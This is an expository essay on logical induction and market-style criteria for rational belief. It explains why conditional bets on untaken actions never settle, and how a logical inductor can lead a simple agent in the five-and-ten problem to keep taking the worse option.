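# Why market-style tests of rational belief leave expectations about untaken actions unconstrained

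## Beliefs as market prices, and an agent that acts on them

A market-style test of rational belief treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 70% must be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. In the oldest version of the test, the reasoner's beliefs fail if someone trading at those prices could make a profit whatever happens. In a more recent version, they fail if a trader's profit could grow without limit while the risk stays fixed. The test began as an argument for the laws of probability. Researchers have since adapted it to reasoners that lack the computing power to work out everything that follows from what they know, and have used such reasoners as parts of agents that make choices.

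To choose, an agent needs beliefs about the options it will reject as well as the one it will take. A bet on what a rejected option would have brought is never decided. Under the usual contract both sides get their money back, so nobody profits from correcting a false belief about that option, and an agent can keep avoiding something good while its beliefs pass the market-style test. Stating this exactly requires a definition of the test, a reasoner that passes it (the logical inductor) and a simple agent that consults the reasoner before acting.

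### Bets that lose whatever happens

Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". In 1937, Bruno de Finetti identified a person's degree of belief with the price at which that person will take either side of a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes both a sentence S and its negation to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells this person a one-dollar bet on each for 51 cents. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the buyer spends $1.02 and gets back $1 whether or not S is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

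Any betting prices that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the axioms allow none, provided the permitted bets are carefully specified. De Finetti called prices that allow no Dutch book "coherent".

Whether these theorems show that incoherent beliefs are irrational is contested. A person with such beliefs can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and might even meet one who takes the losing side, which would give the person a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews these objections and concludes that actual losses cannot be what is wrong with incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, which seems a more promising reading. Someone willing to pay 51 cents for a dollar bet on S and 51 cents for a dollar bet against S values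 a certain dollar at 102 cents, which is a mistake even if no bookmaker exploits it.

On either reading, the standard is too high for any reasoner with limited computing power. The axioms imply that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not computed the digit, and who gives φ a probability of 10% because there are ten digits, violates the axioms. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) uses a similar case, in which a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

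A bookmaker can take advantage of this by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. A bettor is therefore completely safe only if they are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. But no general procedure exists for deciding whether a given sentence is a logical truth. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice also assume logical omniscience.

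### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the betting test but weakens the bookmaker. Its bookmakers are computer programs with limited running time, and a program's success counts against the reasoner only if it makes unlimited profits at limited risk. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such program can exploit. The four parts of the definition are a market, a deductive process, a class of traders and a criterion for exploitation.

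On each day n, the market gives every sentence φ of some formal language a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and some computer program must be able to compute these prices. The sentences can be claims about numbers or about what a given program will output. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, so we can read Pₙ(φ) as the reasoner's probability for φ on day n.

The deductive process determines what shares turn out to be worth. It is a sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The sentences can also report observations, such as the pixels in a webcam image. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Many worlds agree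 with Dₙ, and these are the ones still plausible on day n. Once φ appears in Dₙ, a share in φ is worth 1 in every plausible world. Before φ or its negation appears, the share may be worth 1 in some plausible worlds and 0 in others.

A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, with access to all prices up to and including that day's. It is efficiently computable if it can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Buying one share of φ on day n adds φ − Pₙ(φ) to the trader's holdings, so every trade has zero net value at that day's prices. The trader can gain only later, from new entries in the deductive process or by selling at a different price.

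Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence χ could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price would leave the market with no price at which the trader does neither. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there is such a price somewhere between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells.

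To see whether a trader exploits the market, add up all its trades through day n and value the total in every world that is plausible on day n. Do this for every n and collect the results in one set:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trade of day i and W(…) is its value in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. In money terms, the trader's possible losses are limited, while its possible winnings are unlimited.

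Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the proof appears on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent 9.50 dollars, and in the worst plausible world its shares are worthless, so its net worth there is −9.50 dollars. On day 20 its twenty shares, which cost 10 dollars in total, are worth 20 dollars in every plausible world. After that it gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −9.50 dollars in any plausible world and grows without limit.

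The trader exploits the reasoner only because the mistake persists. If the reasoner had moved the price to a dollar on day 1,001, the trader's profit would have stopped at 500 dollars, and a limited profit of any size does not count as exploitation. The test concerns what a reasoner does in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for example, that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on the 23rd day are changed to zero.

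A trader can also profit from shares that never settle. Take two sentences φ and ψ such that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" enters the deductive process, at least one batch pays out in every remaining world, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars even though nobody will ever learn which batch it is. The criterion can therefore constrain beliefs that no proof or observation will ever confirm, provided that the remaining worlds agree about the trader's profit.

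### How the algorithm combines traders

Garrabrant and colleagues show that this definition can be satisfied by giving an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. The algorithm simulates an economy of traders and sets prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit.

The algorithm works from a numbered list that includes every efficiently computable trader, and it brings trader k into the market on day k. It makes a version of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The version with budget b makes the same trades as the original, but scaled down whenever they could lose more than b in some plausible world. The algorithm then multiplies each version's trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds them all together into one trader, the "trading firm".

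These multipliers amount to starting wealth. The version of trader k with budget b can lose at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so trader k can lose at most 2 × 2⁻ᵏ across all budgets. The first trader can therefore lose at most 1 unit, the second a half, the third a quarter, and all of them together 2.

Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm has no profitable trade. An adjustment rule could raise each price where the firm would buy and lower it where the firm would sell. Because the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (a standard result about continuous maps of a region into itself) guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what already costs a dollar and sells only what already costs nothing, so it gains in no world. The algorithm searches for an approximation close enough that the firm gains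 at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, which keeps its total gain over all days below 1.

So no single trader can exploit the prices. If one did, some budget b would be large enough never to restrict it, and the firm would hold a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits. All the other traders together could lose at most 2, so the firm's profits would also be unlimited, but the prices keep them bounded.

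The proof works with any computable set of multipliers that gives each trader a share above zero and keeps the sum of possible losses finite. The order of the list is also arbitrary, so any trader can be put first and given nearly all the money, and the result is still a logical inductor. That trader will strongly influence early prices, because the others cannot afford to trade enough to move them, and it will lose that influence only by losing bets.

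### What the criterion guarantees

Prices that meet the criterion have many good properties, whichever algorithm produced them. The price of every sentence converges, since a price that kept swinging between, say, 30 and 60 cents would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. Sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted have a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

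Logical inductors also learn to assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. When a sequence of sentences has no pattern that an efficient program could find, the prices approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" therefore approaches 10 cents, if the digits are that hard to predict. Logical inductors also learn to predict their own current prices, and those prices come to match what they expect their later prices to be. Conditioning the prices on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added.

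All this holds in the limit, or with errors that shrink as the days pass, and no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of a given theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and "not a decision-making algorithm", meaning that it does not direct its own computation towards the questions that matter for a decision. They speculate about possible uses in models of bounded agents, but they leave open the relevant problem of how to guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a refutable sentence were true, which a logical inductor does not do.

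### An agent on top of the market

It is nonetheless easy to attach an agent to a logical inductor. Let U be the agent's utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the outcome is. The market prices sentences, so the expected value of U has to come from prices of sentences about U. On day n it is the average of n of them:

Eₙ(U) = (1/n) × [ Pₙ(U > 0) + Pₙ(U > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(U > (n−1)/n) ]

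If on day 10 the market assigns probability 1 to U being 0.5, the five sentences from "U > 0" to "U > 0.4" have price 1, the other five have price 0, and the average price is 0.5.

A conditional expectation uses conditional prices in place of ordinary ones. The price of φ given ψ is Pₙ(φ and ψ) divided by Pₙ(ψ), as in ordinary probability theory. (When Pₙ(ψ) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to 1 by convention.) Each day, the agent computes the conditional expectation Eₙ(U | A = a) for every available action a, where A is the action it takes, and then takes the action with the highest value. Philosophers call this way of ranking actions evidential decision theory.

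The agent is a program, so "the agent's output on day n is a" is a mathematical sentence like any other. The market has to price it before anyone has finished running the program. Suppose the deductive process has worked out both the action and the resulting utility by the next day. The agent then faces a new copy of its decision problem every day, with a record of how its earlier choices turned out.

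The five-and-ten problem is about the simplest test for such an agent. In the general form given in *5 and 10*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, an algorithm that prefers more money to less must choose between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. The difficulty comes from the agent's knowledge of itself. It might reason that it always takes the larger sum, so if it took the 5, the 5 would have to be the larger sum. It would then conclude that it should take the 5. The argument is absurd, but it is hard to say which step an agent with correct knowledge of its own program should reject. To compare its options, the agent has to consider what would happen if its fixed program produced an output that it may not produce.

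Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, put the problem to the agent just described. On day n its action Aₙ is either 5 or 10, and its utility is the amount divided by 10:

Uₙ = Aₙ / 10

Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and Aₙ = 10 otherwise

The correct conditional expectations are 0.5 for taking the 5 and 1 for taking the 10, and the agent takes the 10 if its expectations are tied. The problem involves no chance and no opponent, and the rule that links action to utility is one line of arithmetic that the deductive process can prove.

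A logical inductor may have any prices on finitely many days, so we can't reasonably require the agent to choose correctly on any particular day. A more reasonable standard is that Aₙ converges to 10. Since the only actions are 5 and 10, this means that the agent takes the 10 every day from some day onwards. The criterion does not guarantee this. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor for which Aₙ converges to 5.

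## Why bets on untaken actions never pay out

The agent in the five-and-ten problem compares two conditional expectations, each calculated from ratios of prices. The market sells shares in sentences, not in ratios, so to profit from a wrong ratio, a trader has to combine shares into a bet on what happens if the agent takes a given action.

### Building a conditional contract

A conditional bet can be won or lost like an ordinary bet, but it also has a third possible result. *Handout for Phil 4300*, a sheet of definitions for a philosophy course, describes a gamble on A given B that works like an ordinary bet on A when B is true and pays 0 when B is false.

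A logical inductor's market does not offer such gambles ready-made, but a trader can build one. Let A be the sentence that the agent takes a certain action. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the outcome is either good, with utility 1, or bad, with utility 0, and let U be the sentence that it is good. The conditional price of U given A is

q = P(A and U) / P(A)

To bet on U given A, the trader buys one share of "A and U" and sells q shares of A. The purchase costs P(A and U). The sale brings in q × P(A), which is the same amount, so the whole contract costs nothing at the market price.

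If A and U are both true, the share the trader bought is worth 1 and it owes q on the shares it sold, so it gains 1 − q. If A is true and U is false, the bought share is worthless and the trader still owes q. If A is false, "A and U" is also false, so the trader receives nothing and owes nothing. The contract therefore pays U − q if the agent takes the action and 0 if it does not, where U counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

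For example, suppose A costs 50 cents and "A and U" costs 20 cents, so q is 0.4. The trader buys one share of "A and U" for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of A for 20 cents. If the agent takes the action, the trader gains 60 cents if the outcome is good and loses 40 cents if it is bad. If the agent does something else, the trader neither gains nor loses money.

The construction also works for utilities between 0 and 1. On day 10 the trader buys a tenth of a share in each of the ten sentences "A, and the utility is above 0", "A, and the utility is above 0.1" and so on up to 0.9. It sells q shares of A, where q is now the conditional expectation. If the agent takes the action and the utility is 0.5, five of the ten sentences are true, and the contract pays 0.5 − q.

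Garrabrant and colleagues use this contract in a proof about conditional prices. They put a floor under the price of A before dividing by it, so that the ratio stays bounded. Their trader also stops buying when "A and U" costs more than A, which can happen before the market's prices reflect that "A and U" implies A.

Contracts on an action that the agent takes settle every time. Suppose the agent takes the 5 every day and the conditional expectation for the 5 stays at 0.3. A trader can exploit the market by buying one contract a day and gaining 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each time, so the conditional expectation for the 5 has to approach 0.5. But a contract on the 10 pays 0 every day, whether the market values the 10 at 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Garrabrant writes that bets conditional on the agent taking the 10 "do not matter".

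### The ratio of two vanishing prices

Leave aside for a moment how the agent chooses, and suppose only that A costs 0.01 and will prove false. If "A and U" costs 0.0001, the conditional price of U is 0.01 and the action looks terrible. If "A and U" costs 0.0099, the conditional price is 0.99 and the action looks excellent. A trader that buys one conditional contract gets the following:

| What happens | Contract bought at q = 0.01 | Contract bought at q = 0.99 |
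|---|---|---|
| A true, U true | +0.99 | +0.01 |
| A true, U false | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| A false | 0 | 0 |

Only the case in the last row ever occurs. Once A proves false, a share of "A and U" is worth 0, and both prices were within a cent of that. A trader that somehow works out that the action would have gone well cannot use that to profit from the price of 0.0001. If it buys the share outright, it loses 0.0001, and if it buys the conditional contract, it gets 0. Selling the share outright earns a little but pushes the price of "A and U" towards zero, which doesn't help get the ratio right.

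An error of e in the price of "A and U" shifts the conditional price by e divided by the price of A. An error of 0.001 shifts it by only 0.002 when A costs 50 cents, but by 0.1 when A costs 1 cent, and by 1, the whole range from worst to best, when A costs a tenth of a cent. To determine the conditional price, traders would have to make the error in the price of "A and U" shrink faster than the price of A.

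Traders have a strong incentive to push down the price of A, the claim that the agent takes the untaken action. Let Aₙ be the sentence that the agent takes the action on day n, and suppose that the agent never takes it and that the deductive process refutes Aₙ by the next day. A trader can sell one share of Aₙ on each day n. Only the latest share is ever in doubt, so the trader's net worth never falls below −1, and its gains are the sum of the prices at which it sold. If that sum were infinite, the trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor the prices of A₁, A₂, A₃, … must have a finite sum.

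This rules out a price that stays at 1 cent, and even one that falls as 1/n, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A price of 0.01/n² is low enough, since the sum over all days is then about 1.6 cents. The same sum limits what a trader can earn by buying "A and U" and selling A in a proportion other than q. As long as it is an open question whether the action would have gone well, such a trade could lose in some plausible world, so the trader has to keep its size within a budget. Each share then earns at most about that day's price of A, so the total profit from a false ratio is limited, and the criterion allows limited profits.

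So the better the market predicts the agent, the less it constrains the ratio. If the agent's behaviour were hard to predict and A kept costing 30 cents, a false ratio would show up as a large error in the price of "A and U". But when the agent reliably avoids A, the market easily learns this, and the price of A, on which the ratio depends, drops to almost nothing.

Holding that price up artificially would not help. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested adding wealthy traders that bet on every action, so that the market probability of each one never falls below some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that a conditional contract is void if its condition fails, so a trader with false conditional beliefs loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the action. A high price for the action costs that trader nothing. The traders keeping the price of a false sentence at 5 cents would also lose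 5 cents a share every day to anyone who sold it to them.

A trader can make a riskless profit, though, if the deductive process has already proved that A implies U. "A and U" and A then have the same value in every plausible world, so the trader can buy the first at 0.0001, sell the second at 0.01 and keep the 0.0099. In the same discussion, Eisenstat pointed out that provability could deal with the five-and-ten problem itself. The agent does well if its market always follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives everything already proved a price of 1. Eisenstat regarded the problem as an illustration of decisions in which the agent cannot prove what an action would lead to and has to generalise from experience. The riskless trade isn't available in those decisions.

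When an agent acts on its conditional expectations, the market can keep underpricing a good action, because the agent avoids the action and the contracts on it are void. If the market overprices a bad action, the agent takes it, the contracts settle and traders correct the price.

There is an odd exception when the price of A is exactly 0. Philosophers disagree about what to believe conditional on an event with probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues set every conditional price to 1 in this case, for both U and "not U". The conditional expectation of utility is then 1, the highest possible value, so the agent in the five-and-ten problem would take the 10. This is a side effect of the convention, which they chose because it made their proofs convenient. An underestimate can last only if the price of A is tiny but above zero.

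### Selling the contract before it is void

A trader can profit before a bet settles by buying low and selling high. The market prices "the agent takes the 10 on day 100" long before day 100, so a trader could buy a conditional contract on that sentence early and sell it before the agent acts.

Suppose the trader buys when the conditional price is q₁. By the time it sells, A costs p and the conditional price is q₂. Its share of "A and U" brings in p × q₂, and it pays p × q₁ to buy back the shares of A that it had sold. Its profit is

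p × (q₂ − q₁)

If the ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.99 while A costs 1 cent, the trader makes 0.98 cents. If the ratio stays at 0.01, the trader makes nothing, however wrong 0.01 may be, because a trader profits from resale only by anticipating a change in the price. An ordinary share in a provable sentence can also stay at a wrong price for a while, but a patient trader can hold it until the proof appears and the share pays out. A contract on an untaken action never pays out, however long the trader holds it.

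The trader also cannot count on causing the change itself. Its purchases may push the ratio up, but selling the contracts pushes it back down. Other traders neither gain nor lose by buying the contracts at a higher price, because the contracts will be void. For the same reason, nothing holds the ratio at the wrong value, and a market with the right ratio would also pass the test.

Traders who can foresee that a new proof or observation will move the ratio can make some money by buying beforehand. But their profit per contract is at most the price of A on the day they sell, and that price approaches zero.

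### What the theorems guarantee about conditional beliefs

Of the theorems proven about logical inductors, those about calibration are the most promising candidates for ruling out a false ratio. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the sentences it gives a probability of 80% are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for any sequence of decidable sentences that a program can quickly write out. If the price falls in a given range infinitely often, and the fraction of sentences that are true on those occasions converges, then its limit lies in that range.

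Their theorems on unbiasedness are stronger. Choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each day, by a rule that a fast program can compute from the prices so far and that varies continuously with them. The weights have to add up to infinity. Let tᵢ be 1 if the sentence φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Then the average error

[ w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ) ] / [ w₁ + … + wₙ ]

comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, and if it converges, it converges to 0. It is certain to converge to 0 if the weighted days are far enough apart for a fast program to work out each answer before the market has to price the next sentence.

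To test beliefs about what an action leads to, one would put the weight on the days when the agent takes it. If there are only finitely many such days, the weights have a finite sum and the theorems do not apply. Weighting each day by the price of Aₙ fails too, since those prices also have a finite sum. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorems to combinations of shares, so one could test the conditional contract itself, with a weight of 1 on every day. But its price is 0 by construction and its value is 0 whenever the agent does something else, so the average error is 0 whatever the ratio is.

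A related difficulty arises when sentences come in correlated batches, because a good reasoner can then look badly calibrated for long stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues decided against the natural remedy, which is to check the reasoner's probability for each sentence given the truth values of all earlier ones. This was partly because the probability of any particular record of earlier truth values may go to zero as the record gets longer. They warn that the conditional probabilities then "won't necessarily be reasonable".

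Another candidate is non-dogmatism, the theorem that keeps the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence above zero. The proof uses a trader with one dollar. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. If the price goes to zero, the trader's number of shares grows without limit while its total spending stays below a dollar. The sentence is still true in some plausible world, where the trader's wealth also grows without limit.

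This argument fails for an untaken action because the deductive process refutes the claim that the agent took it. The day after the agent takes the 5, no plausible world is left in which it took the 10, so every share the trader bought is worthless. A sharper theorem, which sets a lower limit on a sentence's price based on the length of the shortest program that outputs it, also applies only to unrefuted sentences.

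A bet that never settles can constrain beliefs better than one that settles quickly. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts logical induction with a simpler market that pays only when someone proves the sentence, so its prices would measure the chance of a proof. A logical inductor instead values shares by plausible worlds, so even a sentence that provably has no proof can keep a price above zero. When a contract is conditional on such a sentence, the joint price is divided by a number well above zero, and small errors in the joint price remain small errors in the ratio. The sentence "the agent took the 10 on day 40" describes a more concrete event, but its price goes to zero, so dividing by it can turn small errors into large ones.

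Garrabrant and colleagues prove closure under conditioning, the theorem that a logical inductor's prices conditional on a fixed sentence ψ are a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. They suppose that some trader exploits the conditional prices, then construct a second trader that copies the first one's purchases with conditional contracts and exploits the original prices, which is impossible. The construction requires the price of ψ to stay above some fixed positive number, which they get from a stronger form of non-dogmatism.

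If the original theory refutes ψ, the theorem still holds, but only trivially. Once both ψ and its negation are in the deductive process, no plausible worlds remain. The set of values that defines exploitation then stops growing, so it has an upper bound and no trader can exploit any sequence of prices. Every computable sequence of prices, including the prices conditional on a refuted action, therefore counts as a logical inductor for the resulting inconsistent theory.

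A second part of the theorem allows the condition to change from day to day, but only by adding to it, so the prices on day n are conditional on ψ₁ through ψₙ together. But on day 100 the agent has to consider taking the 10 that day after taking the 5 on the previous 99 days. If it followed the theorem's pattern, it would be conditioning on having taken the 10 every day so far, which the deductive process refuted on day 2.

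Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors trust their own future beliefs. Informally, they explain that a reasoner should consider a sentence at least 95% likely now, given that it will later consider the sentence more than 95% likely. In the formal theorem, the expected value of "the sentence is true and I will be confident of it" must be at least 0.95 times the expected value of "I will be confident of it", up to an error that goes to zero. If the second expectation is only 0.001, the first can be 0 and fall short by just 0.00095. The conditional belief, which is the first expectation divided by the second, is then 0 instead of at least 0.95. So the theorem leaves the conditional belief open when the chance of becoming confident also goes to zero.

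The same limitation affects the theorems about logical relationships between sentences. If the theory proves for every day n that Aₙ implies Uₙ, then the difference between the price of Aₙ and the price of "Aₙ and Uₙ" must go to zero. Prices of 0.01/n² and 0.0001/n² meet this requirement, although their ratio stays at 0.01. The theorem alone is not enough to determine whether traders who already have a proof could force the two prices closer together.

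In 1993, a mathematician could have given a sensible account of what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof, strictly speaking, anything follows from that assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor's conditional prices to be fairly sensible before a condition is refuted, especially if the refutation takes a long time, but they have no theorem to this effect. This gives little reason for optimism about the agent's own choices, because the deductive process refutes an untaken action within a day. The agent also avoids the action day after day, so the market learns to price it near zero before the day begins.

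## A logical inductor that takes 5 when it could take 10

A trader with enough money can determine the conditional expectation for taking the 10, since settled bets do not. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor in which a single trader, the pessimist, starts with most of the wealth and spends all its money every day on conditional contracts. Some of these contracts hold the conditional expectation for taking the 5 near 0.5, which is correct. The rest hold the conditional expectation for taking the 10 near 0, when it should be 1. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5. The contracts on the 10 are then void and the contracts on the 5 had the right price, so the pessimist has all its money available for the next day.

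### How money holds a price in place

The algorithm sets prices at which the traders' buy and sell orders roughly balance. *Market Logic I*, which sketches a similar market, gives an example with two traders and a good worth at most a dollar. Alice wants to invest 70 cents in the good, and Bob wants to use 30 cents to bet against it. At a price of 70 cents, Alice can afford one share. Bob can sell one he doesn't own, because the 70 cents he receives and his own 30 cents cover the dollar he might owe. Their orders balance, so the price is 70 cents. When both sides stake everything they have, the price is the buyers' fraction of the total stake.

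The same rule applies to a conditional contract. If the conditional expectation is q, a buyer can lose at most q per contract and a seller at most 1 − q. Buyers who stake r dollars can therefore afford r/q contracts, and sellers who stake w dollars can afford w/(1 − q). The two numbers are equal when

q = r / (r + w)

Suppose the pessimist has $99 and bets that taking the 10 would bring a utility of 0. A rival has $1 and correctly bets that it would bring 1. The expected utility conditional on taking the 10 is then 0.01.

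The pessimist also has to defend the price of 0.5 for the 5, but this takes no extra money. The agent can't take both amounts, so only one set of contracts will ever be in force, and the same $99 can back both sets. (The deductive process must already contain the fact that the agent takes only one of them.)

### Three days of accounts

On day 1, the rival spends its dollar buying 100 contracts on the 10 from the pessimist, at a conditional price of one cent each. If the agent took the 10, each contract would pay 99 cents, leaving the rival with $100 and the pessimist with nothing. But the agent takes the 5, so all 100 contracts are void. Contracts on the 5 settle, but they pay 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

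On day 2 a third trader arrives and bets that the 5 is worth less than it is, which lowers the conditional expectation for taking the 5 to 0.48. The pessimist buys nine of the newcomer's contracts and the rival buys one. The agent takes the 5 again, so each contract earns its buyer 2 cents and the newcomer loses 20 cents. The contracts on the 10 are again void.

On day 3 the rival has slightly more money to bet with, but so does the pessimist. The conditional expectation for the 10 rises from 0.01 to about 0.0102, and the agent takes the 5.

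| Day | Contracts on the 5 | Contracts on the 10 | Pessimist's money | Rival's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle, pay 0 | Void | $99.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | Settle, pay 2 cents each | Void | $99.18 | $1.02 |
| 3 | Settle, pay 0 | Void | $99.18 | $1.02 |

The rival is right about both actions, and the pessimist is right only about the 5. Both earn money by being right about the 5, but no bet on the 10 ever changes either account. A logical inductor gives influence to accurate traders by letting them win money from inaccurate ones, so the rival's better judgement about the 10 has no effect.

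### What the construction assumes

Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out the agent's action and utility for day n in time for day n + 1. Until it does, there is a plausible world in which the agent took the 10 and got 1, and the pessimist lost its $99. The algorithm limits a trader's bets by what the trader has left in its worst plausible world, so with slower feedback the pessimist could not trade on day 2. When feedback is slower, Garrabrant has the pessimist bet only on days far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next bet. The agent then takes the 5 on all of those days, so its choices don't converge to 10, although it might take the 10 on the days in between.

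The pessimist must also hold most of the money. Putting it first on the standard algorithm's list gives it 1 unit, which is only half the total. Dividing every other trader's multiplier by 99, which the proof allows, raises its share to 99%. The pessimist's strategy is only a few lines long, so it is on the list of efficiently computable traders anyway.

In the simplified market with two sides, a much smaller majority would be enough to keep the agent taking the 5. If the pessimist has $51 and its rivals have $49, the conditional expectation for the 10 is 0.49, so the agent takes the 5 every day and the balance never changes. If the pessimist has $49 and its rivals have $51, the conditional expectation is 0.51 and the agent takes the 10. The rivals then earn 49 cents on each of their 100 contracts, which bankrupts the pessimist after one day.

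Garrabrant's description leaves out a small expense. The pessimist has to keep the price of "the agent takes the 10" above 0, because at exactly 0 the convention for conditional prices would make the agent take the 10. It does this by buying shares in that claim, which will prove false. But it can let the price fall quickly, to half a cent on day 1, a quarter of a cent on day 2 and so on. If its rivals have a dollar with which to sell these shares, the pessimist loses about one cent in total.

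There is therefore a logical inductor for which the agent's choices converge to taking the 5. Other logical inductors lead the same agent to take the 10. For example, if the richest trader values the 10 correctly, the agent takes it from the first day, the contracts on it settle, and their price stays correct. Both kinds of inductor satisfy the logical induction criterion, so the criterion alone cannot guarantee the better choice. The construction does not show how common the bad logical inductors are.

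### Whether the rivals can catch up

The market also prices claims about digits of π, long computations and everything else the language can express, all of which the pessimist ignores. A clever rival could make large profits on these claims and, one might hope, use them to outspend the pessimist on claims about taking the 10.

In this construction, no rival can grow richer than the pessimist, because the total amount of money is limited. Rivals can win money from each other, but almost none from the pessimist. All the other traders together, including those yet to enter the market, start with 1/99 of the pessimist's wealth, so that is roughly the most any of them can have, however good its bets.

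The only other source of profit is the algorithm's imprecision, which lets the traders together gain up to 2⁻ⁿ on day n. These gains add up to almost 1 unit over all days, which is as much as the pessimist has, so in principle the rivals could catch up. But the algorithm's search would succeed with any positive limit on the daily gain. If the limit is 2⁻ⁿ/99, the gains add up to less than 1/99, and the rivals together can never have much more than 2/99 of the pessimist's wealth. The conditional expectation for the 10 then stays at about 0.02 or less, below the 0.5 it would need to reach.

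The rivals could instead try to lower the price of the 5. If its conditional expectation fell below that of the 10, the agent would take the 10 and their false bets against the 5 would be void. But they would have to outspend the pessimist here too, and each failed attempt would cost them money, because contracts on the 5 settle when the agent takes the 5.

Wealth is not part of the criterion, and the rivals might do better in a logical inductor built differently. But the existence result requires only one market in which they never catch up.

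### A game with chance in it

In 2020 Garrabrant described a game that, unlike the five-and-ten problem, involves chance. An agent always wins if it goes left and wins half the time if it goes right. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the probability of winning given each direction, then goes in the direction with the higher probability.

The logical inductor may put the probability of winning at about one half given that the agent goes right and about zero given that it goes left. The agent then goes right every time. After 1,000 rounds it has won about 500 times, so the market has plenty of evidence that going right wins half the time. Its forecasts could hardly be better on the questions that have been answered. The agent would have won all 1,000 rounds by going left, but the record contains no evidence about going left, and more rounds of going right would not add any. Whether the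 agent ever learns to go left depends on which logical inductor it consults.

The market's predictions about the agent's situation can therefore keep getting more accurate without bringing the agent any closer to the better choice. A long record of accurate predictions is no evidence that the agent's low estimates of its other options are accurate.

### Which errors survive

In the five-and-ten problem, the pessimist takes the 5 whenever its estimate for the 10 is below 0.5, whether that estimate is 0.1 or 0.49. At 0.51 the agent takes the 10 and gets a reward of 1, so traders who buy contracts at 0.51 gain 49 cents on each. Their buying pushes the estimate up towards 1, and the agent keeps taking the 10.

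Suppose the agent has a third option, taking 1, which has a utility of 0.1 but which the market prices at 0.9. The agent takes it, and anyone who sold a contract on it gains 80 cents at the expense of the traders who held the price up. Those traders lose money every day until they run out, and then the price falls. Traders who price an option too low lose nothing as long as the agent doesn't take it, so they can keep its price low forever.

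However, taking an overestimated action corrects the estimate only until the action no longer looks best. When the estimate for the third option drops below 0.5, the agent goes back to taking the 5, and contracts on the third option are void again. The estimate can then stay at 0.45 permanently, even though the true value is 0.1.

Suppose the agent comes to take the same action every time, and that action always brings utility v. Contracts on this action keep settling, so the agent's conditional expectation for it must approach v. The conditional expectations for the other actions can be anything between 0 and v, whatever utility those actions would actually bring. They cannot stay above v by any fixed amount, because the agent would then take one of those actions instead.

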